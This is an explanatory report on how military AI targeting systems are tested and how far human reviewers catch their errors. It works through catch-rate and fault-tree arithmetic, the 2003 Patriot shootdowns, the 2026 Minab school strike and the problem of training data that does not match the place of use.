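# Testing military AI before and after fielding, and how many of its errors people can catch

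## What is tested, who tests it and where people can step in

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and identify objects in video and sensor data and, in some weapons, to attack them. The software makes mistakes, and militaries rely on two safeguards. Before use, testers gather evidence about how a system behaves and judge it against stated criteria, a process called test and evaluation. During use, an operator may review what the software proposes and reject it. Neither safeguard catches every error. No test programme covers every street, season and disguise, so some errors remain in real operations, where the outcome depends on whether a person notices them in time.

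The United States publishes detailed rules on both safeguards, so its terms are convenient to use, but they are not universal. International forums, for example, have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

### How a trained recogniser works

A company might write software to pick out tanks in video from a small drone. No programmer can write rules that separate every tank from every lorry. According to the Pentagon's manual for testing AI in its later stages, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), engineers coded the decision logic of conventional systems by hand, while an AI system derives its logic from patterns in training data.

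For the drone, people first label many thousands of pictures "tank", "truck" or "car". The recogniser is a long calculation that uses millions of adjustable numbers to turn a picture's pixels into one raw score for each class. The numbers start out random, so the scores are useless at first. Training compares each picture's scores with its label and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have favoured the right class. After enough repetitions, the scores are usually right, including on new pictures that resemble the training pictures.

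The software typically converts the raw scores into percentages by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a clear picture of a tank produces raw scores of 5 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for car. The conversion gives tank 98%, and truck and car share the other 2%. The operator does not see the raw scores; the software reports the winning class, tank, and its confidence score, 98%.

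Now the drone passes over a combine harvester, and the training pictures contained no harvesters. The raw scores are 1, −3 and −4. All three are low, but the percentages depend only on the gaps between them, which are the same as before, so the screen again shows "tank, 98%". The percentages have to add up to 100 across the three classes the developer chose, and none of those is "something else". A confidence score therefore ranks the available answers against each other. It is not the probability that the answer is right, though developers can bring the two closer by checking scores against actual results on familiar kinds of pictures.

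Cases like the harvester are to be expected. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of testing in the US Department of the Air Force, says a model in use is certain to meet conditions missing from its training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. It gives the simple example of a model mislabeling an object that was not in its training data, then discusses the case where such a label informs a decision about a target.

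### Three places for a person

A military could use the same recogniser in three ways. The drone could send its picture and the label to an operator, who must approve any attack; software that makes proposals in this way is a decision-support system. The drone could also attack on its own while an operator watches and can call off the attack. Or it could fly out of radio range and attack anything in a given area that the recogniser labels a tank, without anyone reviewing the individual attacks.

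The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its definitions depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The software may find, track and rank candidates, and may guide the missile to its target, as long as the operator decides which of them to attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The watched drone and the unwatched drone are both autonomous weapons under the directive. The watched one is also an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, a narrower category whose design lets operators intervene and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

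A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a particular model of tank does not. So a person selects the targets when the order is to destroy the three tanks at the crossroads, while the recogniser selects them when the order is to destroy any tank of a given model in the valley.

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also depends on intent. A drone that is technically able to hunt alone can still count as semi-autonomous if the military means to use it only on targets that an operator has picked. That limit then comes from orders and training rather than from the software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a wider gap, the lack of any agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons". The directive also applies only to weapon systems, so on a plain reading it may exclude a program at a headquarters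 that only ranks targets on a screen. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the Pentagon would need a new definition to treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon in its own right.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require an operator to approve each attack. In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive says the drafters deliberately left out the words "human in the loop". By this account, people can exercise judgment before the weapon is aimed at a specific target. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships, normally works under an operator's direct control, but the operator can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles are coming in than a person could handle.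 The official also imagines a future air-to-air missile that uses image recognition to search for its target after launch. A commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has fired the missile, but nobody can overrule it after that. The official argues that both cases involve human judgment.

That position is coherent but gives a tester little to measure. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition. The bill it describes would keep the principle and spell it out in checkable requirements: whether operators can supervise the system, whether they can intervene or stop it, whether manual control still works after a failure, and whether the system records how it selected targets. A missile that nobody can call back seems unlikely to meet the requirement that operators can intervene or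 stop it.

The Pentagon's public statements are stricter than its rule. An official told Bloomberg (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*) that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This describes current practice, which can change. The same report covers a revision of targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The directive may change too. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no new text appears to be public yet.

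### From the first pictures to the first update

Testing of the imagined drone begins with the data. The company collects and labels pictures, which need to resemble what the drone will meet. The Department of Defense manual calls for four separate collections. Training pictures are used to set the model's adjustable numbers, and validation pictures, drawn from the same stock, help the developer choose settings. The developer and government testers share a third collection, the test pictures, to measure the finished model. The testers withhold the fourth, the independent test set, from the developer so that the model cannot be tuned to it. This set has no pictures in common with the other three and includes unfamiliar and faulty inputs.

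Developmental testing checks whether the product meets its technical specification. The company and government test teams each run their own tests, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering oversees the work. Two of the usual measures are precision, the share of the software's "tank" labels that are right, and recall, the share of real tanks that it finds. If the test pictures contain 600 tanks, and the software labels 500 objects as tanks and 450 of them are tanks, its precision is 90% and its recall is 75%. Testers also have to repeat the tests on the drone's own hardware, because developers often compress a model to fit a small processor, which can change its behaviour.

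Engineers can infer how most machines will perform between tested conditions. For example, a bridge that holds ten tonnes and thirty will hold twenty. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's developmental test office, explains why this inference fails for machine learning. Small changes in the input can produce chaotic changes in the output, and testers have no underlying theory for interpolating between the points they have tried. Good results at dawn and at noon are therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform at ten in the morning.

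Operational testing instead checks whether ordinary soldiers can accomplish the mission with this drone in conditions close to combat, against an enemy who uses decoys and jamming. Each service has an operational test agency for this, separate from the office that buys the equipment. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent Pentagon office above these agencies, sets standards and approves the test plans of the largest programmes. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers are to examine, among other things, whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it.

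The catch rate measures that ability as the share of a system's wrong outputs that people stop before they take effect. Suppose that in the operational test the recogniser again proposes 500 targets, of which 50 are wrong, and the crew rejects 40 of the 50. The catch rate is 40 divided by 50, or 80%, and ten wrong targets get through. Testers also need to count false rejections, meaning correct outputs that a person overrules, because a crew that refused every proposal would score 100% and be useless. The catch rate also doesn't show how many errors the system made. If the recogniser proposed 500 wrong targets, the same 80% catch rate would let 100 of them past the crew.

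Stopping a supervised weapon only helps if the operator does it before impact. Nobody can stop an unsupervised weapon after launch, so protection has to come from its design, its testing and the choice of where to launch it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that responsibility for safety therefore shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. Similarly, Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said in the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) that he could foresee AI determining which targets to hit, but that people would need confidence that the violence would fall only where they intended it.

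Fielding gives the drone to units for real operations. Officials decide whether the evidence is sufficient for the intended use, and for some autonomous weapons they include the Pentagon's most senior officials. Under the Department of Defense directive, commanders must then use the system only in ways consistent with its design and testing. The drone's operating envelope is the set of places, conditions, targets and uses for which testers have tried it. Test results offer little guidance outside that envelope, and even inside it they become less valid as the surroundings change.

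Then the company retrains the recogniser, perhaps with pictures of harvesters, and sends out a new version, which may be better on harvesters but worse on lorries. So the service that owns the drone runs regression tests, repeating earlier tests to check whether the change has broken anything. The directive requires such testing to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order more.

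The older American practice was to finish developmental testing, then start operational testing, and send a system back if it failed. The National Academies concluded that this division, which had served aircraft well for 70 years, does not work for AI because retraining never really ends. The organisations that do the testing are changing too. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered preparations for a separate command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that a new office for unmanned systems will handle developmental testing, and a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. If the task force keeps all three jobs, the people who deploy a system will also judge whether it is ready, which separate test agencies exist to prevent.

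### The assurance case

All the figures so far come from tests, but the decision to field a system is about its use in war. An assurance case is a structured attempt to connect the two, made up of a claim about the system in use, the evidence for that claim, and an argument that the test evidence applies in the field. The Department of Defense guidebook lists assurance case arguments among its recommended practices.

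For the drone that needs an operator's approval, the claim might be that when trained crews use it by day over open country, no more than 3 in 100 attacks they approve will be aimed at something other than a tank. The evidence is the operational test, in which the crew approved ten wrong targets. If the crew also rejected 30 of the 450 correct ones, it approved 430 attacks in total, and 2.3% of them were aimed at wrong targets.

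The rest of the argument consists of assumptions that the mix of tanks, lorries and farm machinery on the range was like the mix at the front, that the enemy's decoys will be no better than the testers', that the drones carry the same version of the software, and that the crews will have as much time. Writing these down is useful mainly because people can then check or dispute each one separately. For example, if the test crews had a minute for each proposal and crews at the front have ten seconds, the catch rate might fall to 40%. Then 30 of the 50 wrong targets would get through and, with the same number of false rejections, 30 of 450 approved attacks would be wrong, or 6.7%. The claim would then be false, even though the recogniser had not changed and every number in the test report was still correct.

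## Tracing how an error becomes a strike

Testers can look for weak points in an assurance case, such as crews having too little time, by drawing a failure chain. A failure chain is the sequence of faults and missed checks that leads from one error to harm.

### Drawing the chain

The analyst starts with one kind of harm, such as an attack on a civilian building, and lists the steps from the sensor to the release of the weapon. For each step, the analyst records how it can fail, which check should stop the failure, and what that check depends on. The table does this for a version of the drone that needs an operator's approval and whose software also looks up each location in a database of military sites.

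| Step | How it can fail | Check | What the check depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera takes a picture | Dust or dusk hides detail | Software discards poor pictures | A quality threshold that suits local conditions |
| Recogniser labels the object | A harvester gets the label "tank" | Operator looks at the picture | Time, a sharp picture, knowing what a harvester looks like |
| Software looks up the site | The entry is years out of date | Analyst compares the entry with recent imagery | Recent imagery, and a reason to look |
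| Software compares friendly positions | A friendly unit's transmitter is dead | Crew calls headquarters | A working radio, and a headquarters that knows where the unit is |
| Operator approves the attack | Operator approves out of habit | Second officer confirms | The same screen and the same database |
| Weapon flies to the target | Civilians arrive after the approval | Operator aborts | A live picture, a link to the weapon, and enough seconds |

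The last column needs the most care. The operator and the second officer, nominally separate checks, both look at the same screen, which takes its site information from the database that the software used to propose the target. One outdated entry can therefore produce a wrong proposal and also keep both people from catching it.

The analyst should also note whether each check is required. Comparing an entry with recent imagery may be a rule, or analysts may do it when they have time, which is more likely in a test than on the first day of a war.

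### How many wrong targets get through

Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets and 5% of them, or 50, are wrong. As in the drone example, 10 errors get through if reviewers catch 80% of them, and 30 get through if reviewers catch 40%. With no review, all 50 get through.

These figures treat every error as equally easy to catch. Suppose that 30 of the 50 errors come from an outdated database that the reviewers also consult. They catch none of those 30, because the database agrees with the proposal. They still catch 80% of the other 20, which is 16, and miss four. So 34 wrong targets get through, and the overall catch rate is 16 out of 50, or 32%.

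A second reviewer barely helps. The table assumes that each reviewer catches 80% of the errors that a reviewer is able to see.

| Review of 50 wrong targets | Caught | Get through | Real catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, no shared database | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Two reviewers in turn, no shared database | 48 | 2 | 96% |
| One reviewer, 30 errors from a shared database | 16 | 34 | 32% |
| Two reviewers in turn, 30 errors from a shared database | about 19 | about 31 | about 38% |

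In general, if a share *s* of the errors comes from a source the reviewers also rely on, and they catch a share *c* of the rest, they catch (1 − *s*) × *c* of all errors. Here that is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. Even perfect reviewers could not catch more than 40%. Correcting half of the outdated entries would do more than adding a reviewer, since it would remove 15 errors before review.

Testers can easily miss this problem if they plant wrong labels but leave the database correct. The crew then sees only errors it can catch, and the test report gives a catch rate of 80%.

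### Fault trees and STPA

Engineers have two main ways to analyze such a list. The older one is the fault tree, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman nuclear missile. The analyst writes the harm at the top and the events that could cause it underneath, joined by gates. Any one of the events below an OR gate is enough to cause the one above, while the events below an AND gate all have to happen. If those events are independent, the probability that they all happen is the product of their individual probabilities.

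For the 1,000 targets, the recogniser mislabels an object in 2% of proposals and the crew misses a fifth of those errors, so this branch of the tree contributes 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.004. The database is at fault in another 3%. The outdated entry both causes the wrong proposal and prevents the review from catching it, so it should appear in both places in the tree but count once, at the full 0.03. The total is 0.034, or 34 targets. An analyst who treated the review as independent would instead count the database errors as 0.03 × 0.2, or 0.006, and get a total of 0.01, or ten targets.

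A minimal cut set is a group of events that together are enough to cause the harm, with none to spare. The recogniser's mistake belongs to a set of two, because the crew also has to miss it, while the outdated entry is a set of one. Analysts look for sets of one first because no safeguard would prevent the harm.

A fault tree contains only the faults someone thought of, and it suits parts that either work or break. Software and people often cause harm while doing exactly what their designers or trainers intended. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) deals with such cases by treating safety as a problem of control. Leveson and Thomas set out its four steps in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). The analyst names the harms to prevent, draws who controls what and what feedback they get, works out when each command would be unsafe, and then looks for reasons someone might give an unsafe command anyway.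 It can be unsafe to give a command, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

For the drone, "approve" is unsafe when the site is no longer military. A sensible operator might still approve because they believe the software warns about old entries, while the developer assumed that operators would check the dates. No part has broken, so a fault tree that lists broken parts would probably leave this out. An analyst using STPA is more likely to find it, because they have to write down what each person believes and where that belief comes from.

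A fault tree is better for analysing a dead transmitter, a lost radio link or a recogniser with a measured error rate, and it gives a probability of failure. STPA doesn't give probabilities, but it is better at finding missing feedback, confused responsibilities and commands that are safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons STPA found everything the older methods found and more, though this claim needs independent support because Leveson invented STPA. Either way, a test team can use STPA to find out what belongs in the fault tree, then use the tree to estimate how much each fault matters.

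### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its software uses hand-written rules, not machine learning, to sort radar tracks by features such as speed and flight path. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, whose summary the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found faults at nearly every link:

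- **Classification.** As the Tornado descended, the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria covered such missiles from all over the world and were therefore very broad. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.
- **Identification equipment.** A battery can send a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer it. The Tornado's did not. The board considered a power failure likely, of a kind that would not have warned the aircrew. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query.
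- **Operating mode.** The battery was working on its own. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- **Training.** The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats rather than on false alarms.
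- **Time to decide.** They had about a minute. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The dead transponder contributed to both the software's error and the crew's failure to catch it. The software counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the crew relied on the same query to check the software. A person decided to fire, but most of that person's information came from the system that had made the mistake.

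The second shootdown, of an American F/A-18 on 2 April, involved a different kind of fault. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), units kept their launchers on standby as a precaution after the loss of the Tornado. When a track appeared that looked like a ballistic missile, a commander ordered the launchers to "ready" in case the unit had to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptors hit the F/A-18. By this account, nobody gave an order to fire. STPA looks for this sort of hazard, in which a command that is safe in one mode amounts to a launch order in another.

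In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the whole campaign. It criticised the identification equipment's poor performance, the lack of a shared picture of the airspace, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, giving the units millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. An error that happens once in a million observations would still cause two shootdowns in two million. Hardly any test programme could try enough cases to find an error that rare.

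John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that earlier operational tests had already revealed the classification problem. He argues that the Army automated much of the crew's work without asking what would be left for people to do, and then trained crews in routine drills when the job required expert judgment. So the chain began years before the war, when the Army didn't act sufficiently on a test result.

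*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses Patriot as an example of an error of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from a machine. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert. The paper also attributes harm in a case involving the US Navy's Aegis air defence system to a bias against automation, so teaching crews to distrust their software would not be enough.

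*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes a broader problem across 28 air defence systems, in which operators have moved from active control to passive supervision. It argues that real control requires operators to understand how the system makes decisions and where it is weak, to understand the situation around them, and to be able to question the system's output. The Tornado inquiry suggests that the battery's crew fell short on all three. They had little practice with false alarms, no wider picture of the airspace, and about a minute to question a system they had learned to trust.

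### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg article published in the Los Angeles Times. The article is the fullest account of the Pentagon's investigation, but it relies on anonymous officials.

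The investigation remains unpublished. Two officials told The Intercept that its preliminary findings held the United States responsible (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that in October advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the elections, while a Pentagon official said the inquiry was still going on. On 22 November the Russian site 72news.ru (2026), summarising an article in The Atlantic, wrote that the causes had still not been officially stated.

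A United Nations fact-finding mission, using a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", concluded that American forces had failed to update the school's entry in their targeting databases and had failed to confirm that the building was a military objective, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The mission called the strike a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report, and the White House dismissed the UN body behind it. The mission also found that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*. If so, the missiles hit what their planners had aimed at, and the error came earlier.

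The outdated data is the best-supported link. The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that builders had added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and play markings. Officials told Bloomberg that an analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility in 2026.

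The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times report that targeting officials used imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. But seven years before the strike, in early 2019, the walls and markings were already visible in commercial pictures. The officials may have had older images than the report suggests, in which case newer pictures would fix the problem. Or they may have looked at the school without recognising it, which would call for better analysis.

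The software's role is less certain. The military used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff plan strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven helped identify the most important targets in the campaign. Bloomberg's sources said that the Minab site went into Maven with its old classification and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Their account makes the software part of the process that led to the strike, but it does not establish that an AI model chose the school or that a model malfunctioned.

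Reports also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the military used with Maven. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Neither claim shows that Claude had any part in selecting this building.

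People familiar with the campaign blamed those who gather intelligence and build target lists, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the compound had probably been on a list that the military had compiled over decades. Reviewers recheck targets in the last day or two before a strike, but with outdated information they would have had little reason to doubt this one. If this account is right, Minab resembles the 30 database errors in the calculation above, because the wrong entry both led to the proposal and misinformed the people checking it. A source outside the database could have exposed the mistake. Albergotti reports that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

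Bloomberg later gave the same account of the data but described a larger role for AI. Officials said some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. Nobody has explained why they expected that. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, in which people took the absence of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound. The software could have weakened the review even if it worked exactly as its contract required.

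The same officials described two other pressures. Forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had also shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's wider programme, which the administration ended in 2025, had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. That map would have provided a check with its own source of information. It is unknown whether it would have saved the school, and Bloomberg's sources left the question open.

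After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. It has reportedly caught some anomalies. Its value will depend on which records it can access. If it had existed in February, it could have flagged the entry using the analyst's 2019 note only if it had access to the system holding that note.

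## Checking that the data match the place of use

In Minab, the database described a site whose use had changed years earlier. A recogniser can also be out of date, or unsuited to the place where it is used, because it learned from pictures taken at particular times, in particular countries and with particular cameras. Representativeness is how closely the training or test data match the conditions in which units will use the system. According to UNIDIR (2021), the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, an autonomous system needs field data that are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data from its development and testing.

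A test team can check much of this before the drone flies. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends that testers join a project early, and it covers the testing of both datasets and the models trained on them.

### The condition grid

The team first writes down where and how the drone will be used, which is called its operating envelope. This description should be specific enough for the team to count the pictures that match it, such as "daylight, all seasons, farmland and towns, colour or thermal camera, 100 to 500 metres above the ground" rather than "use in eastern Europe". The team then divides the envelope into separate conditions and lists the objects the drone may meet, including civilian look-alikes and enemy decoys.

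| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Open field, edge of a wood, village, town | 4 |
| Weather and ground | Clear, fog or rain, snow, mud | 4 |
| Sensor | Colour camera, thermal camera | 2 |
| Viewing angle | Shallow, oblique, near-vertical | 3 |
| Object | Five military vehicles, three civilian look-alikes, two decoys | 10 |

Each combination is one cell of the grid, such as a thermal image of a tractor in a snowy village, taken at an oblique angle. The table gives 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 10, or 960 cells. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven Smart System, might need 10,000 accurately labelled images to train a single algorithm, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven. That would be about ten images per cell if they were spread evenly, which real collections never are.

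Few teams could fill 960 cells. A common compromise in software testing is to make sure every pair of values occurs together at least once, which here could take as few as 40 combinations. Pairs matter because conditions interact. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, software in an Air Force experiment with AI planning aids matched a weapon to a target without accounting for the weapon's infrared sensor and the cloudy weather. Breaking Defense (2025) noted about the same test that subtle errors like this are harder for a person to catch. A recogniser's data can have a similar gap. If all its snow pictures come from the colour camera and all its thermal pictures from the summer, the totals for "snow" and "thermal" may both look sufficient even though the data include no thermal pictures of snow.

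Counting pictures also overstates how much data a team has. A drone that circles one tank for two minutes at 25 frames a second records 3,000 pictures of the same tank in the same field on the same afternoon. In the grid, these count as one scene. If some of the frames go into the training set and others into the test set, the recogniser will score very well on the test because it was trained on nearly identical pictures.

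The data for every condition also need to include objects that are not targets. Many introductions to machine learning include a story about an army's tank detector that had really learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographers had taken all the tank pictures under cloud. Gwern, a writer who traced versions of the story back through the decades, concluded that it is an urban legend, and that the researchers behind its earliest source had built their dataset in a way that avoided the problem. Gwern considers the risk real but not especially important. It is still easy to check for, because it would appear in a grid as a row with many tanks under cloud and no lorries.

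### How snow changes a test result

Suppose the drone's recogniser finds 95% of tanks in clear weather and 40% in snow. The testers' pictures show 1,000 tanks, 900 of them in clear weather. The unit then takes the drone to a war zone where 70% of the tanks it flies over are in snow.

| | Tanks in the test | Found | Tanks in the theatre | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 855 | 300 | 285 |
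| Snow | 100 | 40 | 700 | 280 |
| Total | 1,000 | 895 (89.5%) | 1,000 | 565 (56.5%) |

The number of missed tanks rises from 105 to 435, even though the model is unchanged and is as accurate in each kind of weather as it was in the test. A commander given only the total, 89.5%, could not have predicted this. Anyone with the two separate figures and a weather record can calculate the model's accuracy in the theatre in advance by multiplying the accuracy in each condition by that condition's expected share and adding the results: 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 40% = 56.5%.

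The same sum shows that new data would help most in snow. Raising the snow figure from 40% to 70% would lift the theatre's total to 77.5%, while making the recogniser perfect in clear weather would lift it only to 58%.

This re-weighting works only for conditions that the testers have sampled. Suppose the forecast is 20% clear, 60% snow and 20% thick fog, and the test set contains no fog. Clear weather contributes 19 points and snow 24, which makes 43. Fog could contribute anywhere from 0 to 20 points, so the total lies between 43% and 63%, and no calculation on the existing pictures can narrow that range. Dropping fog and rescaling the rest would give 54%, but that assumes fog is about as easy as the weighted average of the other two conditions.

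The method also assumes that snow in the test was like snow in the theatre. If the testers took their snow pictures on one range after a light fall, the 40% may not hold for tanks under half a metre of snow. The 40% is also only a rough estimate, because it is based on just 100 tanks.

### When the mix or the meaning changes

Snow makes the inputs look different, which specialists call covariate shift. A recogniser can also do badly because of label shift, where the vehicles look just like those in its test set but a different proportion of them are tanks.

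Suppose the recogniser finds 90% of tanks (its recall) and mislabels 2% of other vehicles as tanks. In a test with 500 tanks and 500 other vehicles, it labels 450 tanks correctly and 10 other vehicles wrongly, so its precision is 450 out of 460, or 98%. On the roads around a town, there may be 50 tanks among 5,000 other vehicles. There it would be right 45 times and wrong 100 times, so its precision would fall to 31% and most of the tanks it reports to the operator would be other vehicles. Its recall would still be 90%, so a test report that gives only recall would not show this drop.

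Testers can correct for this if they know the two rates and have an estimate of the traffic. Counting wrong detections by area also helps, because that figure doesn't depend on how many targets the testers included. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven still produced ten wrong detections per square kilometre assessed long after it reached Ukraine. At that rate, a sector of 100 square kilometres would have 1,000 wrong detections, whether it held 500 real targets or five.

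Some American planners hope that the mix of ships at sea will work in their favour. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview about her book, Manson describes the argument that if commercial ships have had time to leave a stretch of water, nearly everything left in it is hostile, so an algorithm might be good enough even if it cannot tell which ship it has found. The arithmetic is sound if the commercial ships have in fact left. A fishing fleet that missed the warning would change the mix, and the recogniser's earlier test results would not show the change.

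Concept shift, in which the same appearance comes to mean something else, is the hardest of these mismatches to deal with. For example, an army may start to move its drone crews in ordinary white vans. The vans look the same as before, so comparing new pictures with old ones will not reveal the change, and collecting more pictures will not help. An operator looking at the same image cannot catch the system's error either. Somebody has to find out from another source what the vans carry.

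Relabelling can then make things worse. If 5% of the vans carry soldiers and the developer changes the label for all vans to "military", the software will be wrong about 95 vans in 100. It is safer to leave a van off the list of targets unless other evidence, such as where it has been, indicates that it is military. The software can also misjudge military vehicles, because a tank whose crew surrendered or fled an hour ago may look exactly like one that is about to fire.

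### The Air Force and Maven figures

The two best-known sets of numbers on mismatched data are both from before 2025. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) reports one of them, from remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force. Engineers tested an experimental recogniser on data from a sensor with a slanting view of a single surface-to-surface missile, and it performed well. They then tested it on data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90%.

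The 90% was the software's own confidence, and Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the original conditions, so these figures don't show that accuracy fell from 90% to 25%. Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy in real conditions, though Simpson was talking about a test. He also didn't say how many pictures the test used. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account doesn't show which change hurt performance, whereas a team with a grid would have changed them one at a time.

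The confidence figure is more worrying, as Simpson also thought. A crew ordered to ignore anything below 80% would probably have accepted most of the wrong answers. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, says in the article that such failures usually come from having too many pictures from one vantage point and too few from others. Developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but militaries often have plenty of overhead imagery and little else, and they can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missile launchers from every side.

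Maven's algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia in 2017. Later, according to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says the early training data came from the American campaign in Afghanistan, which fits this pattern.

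*NYT*, an article in the Kyiv Independent (York, 2024), relays figures from Bloomberg: soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, and Maven about 60%, or 30% in snow. Air Force Times gives the same numbers but describes the targets as objects in general and the conditions as bad weather or poor visibility, so these secondhand accounts leave it unclear exactly what was tested. Neither gives the soldiers' score in snow, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of Maven's drop was due to the algorithm and how much to tanks being hard to see in snow.

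Planners also can't apply the 60% to another place without knowing the mix of pictures in the test. If a third of them showed snow, Maven must have scored 75% on the rest, but if only a tenth did, it scored about 63%. That is a considerable difference for somebody planning a summer campaign.

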